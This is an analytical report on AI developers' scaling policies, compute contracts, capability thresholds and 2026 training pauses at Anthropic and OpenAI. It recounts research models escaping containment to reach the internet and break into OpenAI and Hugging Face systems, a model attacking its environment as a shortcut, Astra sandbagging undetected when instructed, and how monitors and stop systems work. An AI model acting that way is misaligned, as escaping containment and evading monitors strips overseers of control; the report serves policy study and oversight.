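A successor with ten times the computation needs chips, buildings and electricity that take years to arrange. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its stock-market listing, describes such orders in unusual detail. Rijo reports that the company had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion by early November, almost all for computing and infrastructure.

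Eight days later another amendment raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About $70.7 billion of this is due in the year to September 2027, $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company has to arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue it will bring. The company also has to arrange that capacity before it knows how dangerous the models trained on it will be.

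Some commitments are firmer than others. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists minimum payments to three suppliers: Google gets $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion. Anthropic owes these amounts whether or not it uses the capacity, and if it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. It can cancel parts of the Microsoft contract only if Microsoft breaks the agreement or fails to deliver. By contrast, either side can end Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX on 90 days' notice after initial periods that run until early 2027. In *Anthropic, Amended*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculate that about $213.8 billion of the total depends on conditions such as a supplier's financing or carries a right to terminate. Nearly all of that money is due after September 2027.

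These terms oblige Anthropic to pay for capacity, but not to train models with it. Chips that train models can also run finished models for customers, though not always as efficiently, so the company can shift much of its capacity between the two uses. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes software that Anthropic built to assign different kinds of work to chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD.

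It is less certain whether enough customers would want the extra capacity. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Most of that went to research and development, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Serving customers cost $2.4 billion, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. If Anthropic had stopped all research and training, customers would have had to use about 3.7 times as much computing as they did to take up the freed capacity.

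A short training pause would have been much easier for Anthropic to absorb. In the third quarter of 2026 it had $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its long-term contracts. It says it buys this capacity when demand is high. Chips freed by the pause could have met some of that demand, allowing Anthropic to reduce its short-term purchases as the contracts permitted.

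Over time, the two uses depend on each other. Customers mostly pay for recent models, and Kahn notes that many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. If Anthropic stopped releasing better models while its rivals continued, it might lose the customers it needed to keep the chips in use. It would then have an incentive to resume training, because it would owe the minimum payments under its contracts anyway, and a new run on idle chips would add little to its costs.

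Anthropic could nevertheless afford to wait for some time. Sean puts its cash and short-term investments at $131.9 billion at the end of September 2026, nearly twice the payments due over the following year. It has other expenses, but a training pause of several months would not by itself stop it from paying for its chips. A halt of several years would be far harder to finance, unless revenue from its existing models kept growing or its suppliers agreed to new terms.

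## Anthropic's scaling policy: safety buffers and the biology threshold of 2025

A developer that knows how far its models are from a dangerous capability can avoid overshoot by stopping before they reach it. Anthropic built its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 around this idea.

### How the 2023 policy limited overshoot

The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Anthropic (2023) placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, the level for models with early signs of dangerous abilities but little practical use to an attacker. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic had to have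 containment measures, mainly security against theft of the weights, in place before training an ASL-3 model, and deployment measures against misuse before anyone, including its own staff, used the model.

Anthropic expected overshoot to be a practical problem because testing a model during training takes effort, and a serious test may require fine-tuning the model first. A run could therefore pass the threshold before anyone had the result. The company promised to test for the next level after every fourfold increase in effective compute. It also aimed for a sixfold safety buffer, so that tests would come back positive at one-sixth of the effective compute at which the danger begins.

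The buffer had to be larger than the interval between tests. Suppose the danger begins at 6 units of effective compute, so that tests turn positive at 1 unit. In the worst case, Anthropic tests a model at just under 1 unit and gets a negative result. The next test is due at just under 4 units and comes back positive. Effective compute can still grow by a factor of 1.5 before the model becomes dangerous, so training can safely continue while staff run and interpret the test.

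If effective compute grows by a factor of *G* a year, an *F*-fold rise takes

12 × ln *F* / ln *G* months.

If growth is tenfold a year, the fourfold interval lasts about 7.2 months and the sixfold buffer about 9.3, which leaves 2.1 months in the worst case. Tenfold is a round number, but it is close to an example in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), where threefold growth in computation and threefold better algorithms produce ninefold growth a year.

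| Growth in effective compute per year | Fourfold interval | Sixfold buffer | Time left in the worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 times | 15.1 months | 19.6 months | 4.4 months |
| 10 times | 7.2 months | 9.3 months | 2.1 months |
| 100 times | 3.6 months | 4.7 months | 1.1 months |

These figures describe the trend across successive models, and a single training run can move faster. Suppose a new model gets ten times the computation of its predecessor, at a steady rate over nine months, and the predecessor only just missed the trigger. The new model matches its predecessor after 0.9 months, is due for its next test after 3.6 months, and reaches the dangerous level after 5.4 months. Anthropic would have 1.8 months to test the model and stop the run. If it finished the run instead, the model would have 1.67 times the effective compute at which the danger begins.

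Anthropic also promised to test every three months, whatever the growth in computation, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools.

If a test came back positive and the containment measures were ready, Anthropic would activate them and continue training. If the measures weren't ready, it would pause and investigate. If the tests turned out to have been too cautious, it would write new ones, but if the model was close to the next level, Anthropic would not resume training until the measures were in place. If a model had already passed the level, the company would lock down access to the weights at once, and its executives would consider deleting them. Well before it signed the computing contracts that now make a long halt so expensive, Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

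### Why the sixfold buffer did not last

Anthropic replaced the fixed buffer after 13 months. Its log of policy changes lists several ways it fell short in the first year (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic finished its latest tests three days late, and some of them left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as having it reason step by step. In one area, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer.

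Three days hardly matter, but the missing buffer was a problem with the whole design. Knowing that a test turns positive at one-sixth of the dangerous level requires predicting how well a model with six times the effective compute would do at the dangerous task. Anthropic said it could not make such predictions confidently with its techniques. It judged the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but GPT-4's sudden reversal on Hindsight Neglect shows how that assumption can fail.

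Version 2.0 of the policy, from October 2024, kept the fourfold interval but called only for informal estimates of how further scaling would affect a model's capabilities. It also lengthened the three-month interval to six months. Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it rises 3.2-fold between tests six months apart, compared with 1.8-fold between tests three months apart. The longer interval can still shorten the detection lag if a rushed test would have missed the ability.

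Another change in version 2.0 served part of the buffer's purpose. Under the 2023 policy, a model triggered a response by passing a test that Anthropic had specified in advance. From October 2024, Anthropic had to make the case that a model was still far enough from the threshold. If it could not, it had to act as though the model might have crossed. Uncertainty alone could therefore trigger a response, which amounts to a safety buffer of unknown size.

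### Claude Opus 4 in May 2025

This trigger was met in May 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), by then at version 2.2, kept the commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards are in place. METR quotes the threshold as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them.

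Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the threshold requiring them, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. Anthropic (2026) described biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could not argue convincingly that the risk was low, but these results were not strong evidence that the risk was high either.

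The most visible new safeguards were classifiers, separate AI models that check users' requests and the main model's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic had outlined this system in October 2024, along with access controls, slower monitoring of past conversations and a rapid response to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. It was therefore already building the safeguards at least seven months before it needed them. The release of Opus 4 determined when that period ended, so it doesn't show how long the work takes. But if Anthropic had started only when it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, it might have had to delay the release for months.

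Eight days before the release, Anthropic also made the security standard easier to meet. Version 2.2, effective 14 May, no longer required ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders. The company argued that the weapons risk came mainly from many people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely to lead to this than a theft by one of a few employees. That ranking of the risks is reasonable, but Anthropic can't recall a stolen copy of the weights the way it can fix a jailbreak.

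OpenAI reached a similar point within weeks. In June 2025 it warned that it expected its coming models to reach its High threshold in biology. On 17 July it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. This was the first model it treated as High in biology. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and that it was applying the safeguards as a precaution.

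### When overshoot is zero or negative

The lag is negative if the effective response comes before the crossing. Anthropic's lag for the public release was zero if Opus 4 was the first Claude model above the threshold, because the safeguards arrived with the product, and negative if a later model was the first to cross. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, safeguards introduced three months before the crossing apply to a model with 56% of the effective compute at which the danger begins.

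An earlier model may also have crossed the threshold unnoticed, though there is no direct evidence that one did. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 without ASL-3 safeguards. If that model was already above the threshold, the lag was about three months, long enough for a 1.7-fold rise in effective compute at the same rate. Anthropic had tested the model fairly thoroughly, and METR mentions trials of how much it helped novices and tests of its ability to automate parts of the work. But METR also notes that OpenAI described versions of its deep research system without safeguards as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

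Later research may never establish when the threshold was crossed. Anthropic supported a large trial in a real laboratory but describes the results as ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Since only the date of Anthropic's response is certain, the overshoot could be negative, zero or a few months' worth of progress.

### What false alarms cost

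A precautionary trigger will sometimes fire for a model that is not dangerous. Let *p* be the probability that the model has really crossed the threshold, *H* the harm that early safeguards would prevent if it has, and *C* the cost of the safeguards. On average, acting early is worthwhile if

*p* × *H* > *C*.

Suppose *H* is $10 billion. Safeguards that cost $50 million are then worthwhile if the probability is above 0.5%. A six-month pause in the $1 billion training run from the earlier example would cost about $667 million if the chips stood idle, so it would be worthwhile only if the probability were above 6.7%. These figures are invented, but they show why a company might add classifiers on a suspicion but demand much better evidence before it stops training. Anthropic found the cost of ASL-3 reasonable and warned that this might not hold for higher levels.

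A filter for dangerous biology can also block legitimate research and teaching. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its classifiers for this reason, but it then has to decide whom to trust.

Acting before a danger is confirmed also weakens the warning to others. Anthropic had hoped that reaching an important threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act, but its announcement that it could not rule out the danger turned out to be a weak argument for doing so.

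A developer can avoid a false alarm by raising the threshold, as Anthropic did in 2024 for models that can copy themselves and operate alone. It decided that the abilities it had originally specified did not justify ASL-3, and that a model reaching them would lead only to further tests and faster preparation. That judgement may well have been correct, but it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a company raised a threshold because it learned the threshold was too low or because it found it inconvenient.

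### Similar biology scores in open-weight models

Developers cannot rely on classifiers to protect open-weight models such as gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released on 5 August 2025. Zhang (2026) summarises OpenAI's biology tests in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. On a test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, the practical know-how scientists usually gain in the lab, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below o3, a leading closed model that OpenAI had released in April. Two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, performed comparably. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

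DeepSeek released R1-0528 on 28 May 2025, six days after Claude Opus 4 came out. The catch-up lag on this test was about six weeks, counted from o3's release. Zhang cites Epoch AI's general estimate of six months to a year. One test is not enough to overturn that estimate, particularly when several models have such similar scores.

A difference of 1.2 points may also mean little. If a model answers 200 questions and gets about 60% right, chance alone typically shifts its score by around 3.5 points. The safest reading is that the test could not clearly distinguish the open-weight models from o3.

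The result does show that open-weight models could give advice on laboratory problems at a level close to the best closed models on this test. Like the exam questions in Karnofsky's example, it does not show that the models could guide a novice through making a weapon. It also does not show that open-weight models had reached the ability that prompted the precautions of May and July, because OpenAI had not rated o3 as High and the comparison did not include Claude Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent.

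Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine learning professor at Mila, a research institute in Montreal, who told Canadian members of parliament in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Anthropic's models did well on biology tests, but the company still could not tell whether the models were dangerous, which suggests that tests cannot always show danger either.

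OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss could add new biological risk, according to Zhang, but it published the weights anyway. The release is easier to defend because comparable DeepSeek and Kimi models limit how much risk one more can add. But every developer can make the same argument, using the previous release as its baseline, while the total risk keeps rising. Anthropic anticipated this in 2023 and, to avoid a race to the bottom, excluded other companies' language models from the baseline for measuring its own.

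### From a promise to pause to a conditional delay

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, a complete rewrite from February 2026, gives competitors a much larger role. Anthropic made the change because, according to its announcement, the thresholds had proved ambiguous, governments had moved slowly, and some of the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. For example, the announcement cites a RAND study that describes security against the most capable state attackers as currently not possible. The new policy adds that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

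| Version | Tests or reports | Safety buffer | Pause or delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Tests at every fourfold rise in effective compute and every three months | Sixfold, as a target | Pause if safeguards are not ready |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (from October 2024) | Tests at every fourfold rise or six months of post-training improvements | No fixed size, informal estimates | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards |
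| 3.0 to 3.4 (from February 2026) | Risk Reports every three to six months, with extra analyses for some models | None specified | Delay promised only under certain competitive conditions |

Version 3.4 of the policy took effect in July 2026 and was still current in early December (Anthropic, 2026). In it, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in two cases. The first is if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The second is if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched. A model is "highly capable" if it crosses the policy's threshold for AI that automates AI research, so a model that crosses only a biology threshold triggers neither promise.

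Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against the use of its models to help with known biological and chemical weapons. A further threshold covers new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model reaches it if it can provide a well-funded team with the scarce expertise of a world-leading specialist. At this threshold, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 across more uses of its models. It also recommends much stronger security for the whole industry, but doesn't commit to adopting it alone.

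In 2025, this higher threshold concerned substantial help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out such help from Claude Opus 4.6, so the ambiguity of May 2025 had reached the higher threshold within nine months. In May 2026, Anthropic revised the threshold's definition to more closely match the danger it had in mind. The revision may improve the threshold, but any measurement of overshoot now depends on which version it uses.

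Anthropic may also now justify going ahead partly by pointing to the risks that other developers' models already pose. If this argument plays a major role in a decision, the company must publish an analysis of its competitors and get approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. These requirements limit the argument's use, but the 2023 policy did not allow it at all.

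Critics objected most strongly to the loss of the general promise to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says Anthropic had committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Firstpost reports that the company attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi writes that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now see safety promises from any AI company as worthless.

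The 2023 text largely supports the critics. It allowed Anthropic to loosen its limits in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, but not because of ordinary commercial competition. Anthropic can fairly reply that the policy always allowed amendments and that a pause by one company may achieve little. But Anthropic acknowledged in the new policy that the situation it feared, in which a responsible developer stops and less careful rivals continue, had not yet arisen. In May 2025 its safeguards were ready, so it did not have to choose between pausing and breaking its promise.

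Anthropic can still pause voluntarily. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues for slowing AI development but calls halting it infeasible and undesirable. In November 2026 the company postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks to improve the security of its weights and the alignment of its models, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the delay. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it rises 1.3-fold in six weeks. The delay may reduce effective compute by less than this, because a run that starts later can use better algorithms.

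### Forecasting the next tier

A trigger that fires early helps only if the safeguards are ready or the developer is willing to wait for them. Forecasts can give the developer time to prepare. The 2023 policy had Anthropic predict before each training run how likely the model was to reach the next level. These predictions were only meant to inform its leadership.

Similarly, developers that sign the European Union's code of practice have to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has already reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on surveys or forecasts made with other developers. Developers also have to explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

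The early end of such a range matters most for planning. If a developer expects to reach the next tier in four to twelve months and needs seven months to build the safeguards, it should start now, even though the middle of the range is eight months away. OpenAI's public warning of June 2025 came only about a month before it released ChatGPT agent, too late for anyone outside the company to build much in response.

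The code requires measurable tiers, but Anthropic's experience suggests that in biology a developer may be unable to tell whether it has reached a tier, even after extensive testing. Nobody could then check whether its forecast was right.

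## OpenAI's Astra: release and training pauses after a cyber threshold was crossed

Hacking ability is easier to test directly than the ability to help with a biological weapon. A tester can ask a model to break into a well-protected web browser on an isolated computer and see whether the attack works. OpenAI ran such tests on Astra in the summer of 2026, before releasing it. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that Astra might have reached Critical, the company's highest cybersecurity threshold. It confirmed this on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later.

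OpenAI also paused part of its training that summer, and in September it halted work on its most capable models for eleven days. It has published enough dates to reconstruct most of what happened.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 5 July | OpenAI starts responding to a break-in by one of its own research models, which also affected the company Hugging Face |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra |
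| 18 August | OpenAI reports a two-week pause in some RL training, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large run |
| 1 September | OpenAI finds that Astra meets the Critical threshold |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra to selected organisations |
| 4 September | ChatGPT Pro and Business customers start to get access |
| 20 September | Another research model gains limited internet access, and OpenAI halts training and evaluation of its most capable models |
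| 1 October | The halt ends |
| 18 November | OpenAI publishes its standard of stopping a model within 35 seconds |

### What counts as Critical in cybersecurity

An exploit is a method of using a software flaw to do something the system's owner has not allowed. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maintainers don't yet know about, so they have had no chance to fix it. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the announcement of 7 August, a model reaches Critical if it can do either of the following:

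- find zero-days and develop working exploits for them, at every level of severity, in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention
- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from beginning to end, given only a general goal.

No particular test score marks the cyber threshold. OpenAI rated its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only High, although Sol scored 78.5% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working exploits. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares Astra with Sol on this test and several others.

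| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench (known flaws) | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench, new version (flaws disclosed June to August 2026) | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| ExploitGym (known flaws) | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| SRE-Bench (working out how a program functions without its source code) | 55.9% | 88.0% |

ExploitBench uses flaws that have been public for some time, so a model may have read about them during training. OpenAI built the new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra's score fell to 39.0% on this version, but that was about seven times Sol's score, compared with 1.3 times on the original test. A developer that relied on the original test would have badly underestimated the improvement, because Astra had reached the maximum score of 100%.

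OpenAI also asked experts to test Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the announcement of 1 September, reports that the model found previously unknown flaws in both and developed working exploits. These results are much closer to the definition than a benchmark score is. Concluding from these examples that the model could do the same to "many" critical systems still takes some judgement, and OpenAI made that judgement itself.

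### How long detection and decision took

OpenAI reached its first conclusion on the evening of 6 August, after a few days of tests and expert assessments, and published it the next day. This was a very fast decision for a large company.

The detection lag is much harder to estimate. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips in Texas, in its largest training run so far, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The model must have gained its hacking ability before the August tests, but OpenAI has not published results from earlier checkpoints that would show when, so the lag could be days or months.

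OpenAI calls Astra the first model it has designated as Critical, but an earlier model may already have crossed the threshold. The research model behind the July break-in was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI never planned to release it. If that model was already at Critical, OpenAI took at least a month to recognise the capability. One break-in doesn't establish that it was, because the definition requires either exploits for many well-protected systems or a new kind of attack on a well-protected target.

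Future threshold crossings may take longer to detect. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers told Astra to do badly on purpose, it could do so without OpenAI's monitors noticing. Astra also has more control over its written reasoning than Sol, and the monitors rely partly on that reasoning to tell what a model is doing. There is no evidence that Astra held back in the threshold tests, and it scored too well for holding back to have changed the result. But if a later model held back without being told to, its developer could miss that it had crossed a threshold.

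OpenAI took another 25 days to get from "cannot rule out" to a definite finding. Anthropic did not reach a definite finding on biology in 2025 because its tests were inconclusive. The wait probably mattered little for safety, since OpenAI had started its precautions on 7 August. It paused Astra work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, strengthened the protection of the weights, and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent. It also arranged for government agencies and AI safety organisations to test Astra.

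It is harder to say whether OpenAI followed its own framework. In 2025 the framework called for OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company said it would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. In a single announcement on 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. If the duty to halt began with that finding, it ended the same day. But some Astra training and testing continued between 7 August and 1 September, so if the duty began on 7 August, OpenAI complied only if it had already specified adequate safeguards.

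OpenAI is now rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### Two reasons for the August pauses

The threshold was only part of the reason for the pauses of August 2026. In July, during an internal cybersecurity test, an OpenAI research model got past the controls that should have kept it off the internet. It broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Astra was not involved.

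OpenAI first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case.

OpenAI has not published the dates of its two-week pause in RL, but on 18 August it described the pause in the past tense. If the full two weeks had ended by then, the pause began by 4 August, at least two days before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. *Path to Astra* says OpenAI paused this training after the Hugging Face incident to make its training systems more secure. Fortune (2026) also reports that the incident led to the pause, and that the evidence about Astra led to further security restrictions. The pause was therefore probably a response to the incident, and would probably have happened even if Astra had tested well below Critical.

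Because of the threshold finding, OpenAI required its strictest security for all Astra work, extended monitoring, and delayed the release. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model*, reports that the delay lasted several weeks and that the company used it to develop guardrails against hacking.

| Work at OpenAI | What happened to it |
| --- | --- |
| Research use of frontier models with code execution or tools that could reach the internet | Stopped immediately after the July incident, resumed case by case |
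| RL on the latest models intended for deployment | Paused for two weeks, exact dates unpublished |
| Astra work below the new security standard | Paused from 7 August, much of it still paused on 18 August |
| Largest planned RL run | On hold on 18 August, restarted on 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Still on hold on 1 September |
| Smaller-scale training and evaluation | Continued or resumed under stricter controls |
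| Products already on sale | No pause announced |

The largest training run matters most for capability overshoot because OpenAI meant it for future versions of Astra. The company held the run back while it set higher safety and security requirements for the training environment. It restarted the run 21 days after the first finding about Astra, so it was already training a successor when it formally found, four days later, that Astra had crossed the threshold.

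The announcements differ slightly on whether this run had begun before the hold. On 18 August OpenAI called it "planned", but on 1 September it wrote that it had "restarted" a run it had paused. If the run had already begun, OpenAI could presumably continue from a checkpoint and lose only time; otherwise, the hold only postponed its start.

OpenAI also continued to do a great deal of automated research while the largest training run was on hold. In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every workday of human labour, according to Fortune. An agent-workday isn't necessarily worth as much as a day of a researcher's time, and OpenAI didn't say how much of this work went into making models more capable.

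If capability doubled every four months, it would rise by a factor of 1.15 in the 25 days between the two findings. OpenAI's actual increase was probably smaller because of the pauses. Outsiders could measure it only if OpenAI published scores on the same tests for the version of Astra it assessed in early August and the one it released in September. OpenAI would also have to disclose what its unreleased models could do on both dates, since the largest run was meant to improve on Astra.

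### What monitoring costs

OpenAI estimated in August that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (fragment of text) it produces and pass possible problems to AI investigators, which are more thorough but use more computing power. The investigators check the model's actions and reasoning for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to get around safeguards.

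The 20% applies to inference, the running of a model, and OpenAI warned that the overhead varies a lot between kinds of work. RL includes a great deal of inference, because a model has to attempt a task before the training process can reward it. If these attempts used 60% of the computing in an RL run, monitoring all of them would add 12% to the run's total computing.

Monitoring slows progress at a company with a fixed number of chips. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a 12% increase in the compute needed for training sets a developer back by about 18 days. This is slightly longer than a two-week pause, but the monitoring provides continuing protection. The delay occurs only once, and progress then continues at the old rate as long as monitoring keeps taking the same share of the computing.

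OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as Sol use tools in RL training or evaluation. On 7 August, it extended the requirement to all tool use by Astra. Since the release, it has also monitored customers' tool use, which it says takes significant computing power.

### Who got access, and to what

On 3 September, 27 days after the first threshold finding, OpenAI first released Astra to a limited group of organisations in Daybreak, its cyber defence programme. Hall (2026), in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*, reports that customers on the Business plan and on Pro, which costs $100 or $200 a month, began to get access the next day. Subscribers to the $20 Plus plan had to wait longer.

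Before the release, OpenAI submitted Astra to the US government for review under a voluntary agreement. According to Fortune (2026), the details of the agreement are not public, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, declined to explain the process. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the review could have delayed the release, or how much of the 27 days it took.

Millions of people could soon use the public version of Astra, which can check code for security problems and help fix them. At launch it refused more advanced work, such as writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real. OpenAI at first allowed only a small group of testers to use this skill, which had made the model Critical, and planned to extend access to more defenders through Daybreak in the following weeks.

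This arrangement limits spread overshoot only as long as Astra keeps refusing prohibited requests. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the refusals, someone who made ten attempts would succeed at least once 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows why OpenAI needs the further defences it has, including classifiers and stricter limits on accounts it considers risky.

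OpenAI warned that the checks might also interrupt harmless work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity, especially when an agent runs for a long time. ChatGPT may ask users to review an action before the agent continues, but in software built on OpenAI's API, the checks stop the task. OpenAI said that the launch restrictions were tighter than it ultimately intended. Because it has kept the weights private, it can loosen or tighten the restrictions as it learns how people use the model.

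### The halt of September

The next pause came 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest RL run. On 20 September, a research model in training gained limited internet access. The incident involved no new capability threshold, but it shows how long OpenAI took to stop a misbehaving model.

OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged the alert three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The whole sequence took up to 2 hours and 48 minutes.

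The alert arrived in 15 minutes, half the time OpenAI's August targets allow. For the most serious category of alert, the targets give staff another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. If this alert was in that category, the stop came about two hours later than the targets allow.

OpenAI then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. During the suspension, the company investigated the cause and added blocks at two independent layers of its defences, so that a failure in one would no longer be enough to let a model out.

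OpenAI abandoned the run that had caused the alarm and planned a new one with better alignment training. Starting over discards the work saved in the run's checkpoints, which a pause would keep. It can be worthwhile if the training may have taught the model to behave badly, since resuming from a checkpoint would preserve that behaviour. OpenAI hasn't published how large the run was or how much of it was complete, so the amount of work lost is unknown.

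Customers could keep using Astra during the halt. On 29 September OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's system card about dots, always-on agents powered by the model. Research on a company's best models carries different risks from extending the uses of a model it has released. 日本時事新聞 lists OpenAI's reasons for controlling research more tightly. Models in training have not yet had all their safety training and reviews, and they take huge numbers of actions that no person checks individually. Researchers also use models in larger groups than customers normally do, including 10,000 agents that worked together on a famous mathematical problem. If stopping a group of that size takes an extra hour, the agents can do more work in that hour than one agent could do running continuously for a year.

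Control Room, the stopping system that OpenAI described in November, takes at most 35 seconds to stop a model once someone decides to. This figure isn't directly comparable to the two and a half hours in September, which include the failed automatic stop and however long it took someone to notice that the run was still going. If OpenAI had needed 15 minutes for the alert, three for the acknowledgement and 35 seconds for the stop, the September incident would have lasted just under 19 minutes. If staff had used the full 30 minutes to investigate, it would have lasted about 46.

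The new system also makes stops less likely to fail. It acts on the computers that run the models, so it works even if a researcher's program has no working stop function. If Control Room itself fails, the models' output stops too. The remaining 35-second delay exists because the system stores each model's permission to run for a short time before checking it again. OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay, although almost all of the delay in September had other causes.

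### Does a pause make AI safer?

Supporters of pauses argue that developers sometimes need time to meet a safety standard and should not train stronger models until they have met it. Sceptics worry about an overhang, in which developers keep buying chips and having ideas during a pause, so they may make up the lost progress in one jump when training resumes. Competitors who don't pause can meanwhile catch up or take the lead.

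OpenAI's best evidence for the first view is its work in August, when it separated risky research from the internet, removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and monitored more of its models' activity. It says meeting the new security requirements caused substantial costs and delays to frontier research. On 20 September, its monitoring detected the problem within 15 minutes, but OpenAI had been monitoring frontier RL runs before August and might have caught it without the August changes.

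Astra also behaved better than Sol. In one test based on the July incident, OpenAI gave the models very hard or impossible tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding systems as a shortcut. Sol tried to in 48% or 56% of cases (OpenAI's announcements differ), and Astra never did. But OpenAI credits much of Astra's improvement to long-running alignment work, including changes to pretraining. That work must have begun long before August, so the pause cannot explain the whole difference.

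The September incident is also the best evidence against the August pause. OpenAI had paused training to secure the training environment, yet a model still found a way to reach the internet about three weeks after the largest run restarted. A supporter of pauses could answer that OpenAI should have paused for longer to test its defences. A sceptic could reply that some weaknesses appear only when a capable model is running, so a longer pause might not have found this one. Both could be right, since OpenAI now has its strongest models continually attack its containment to find such weaknesses.

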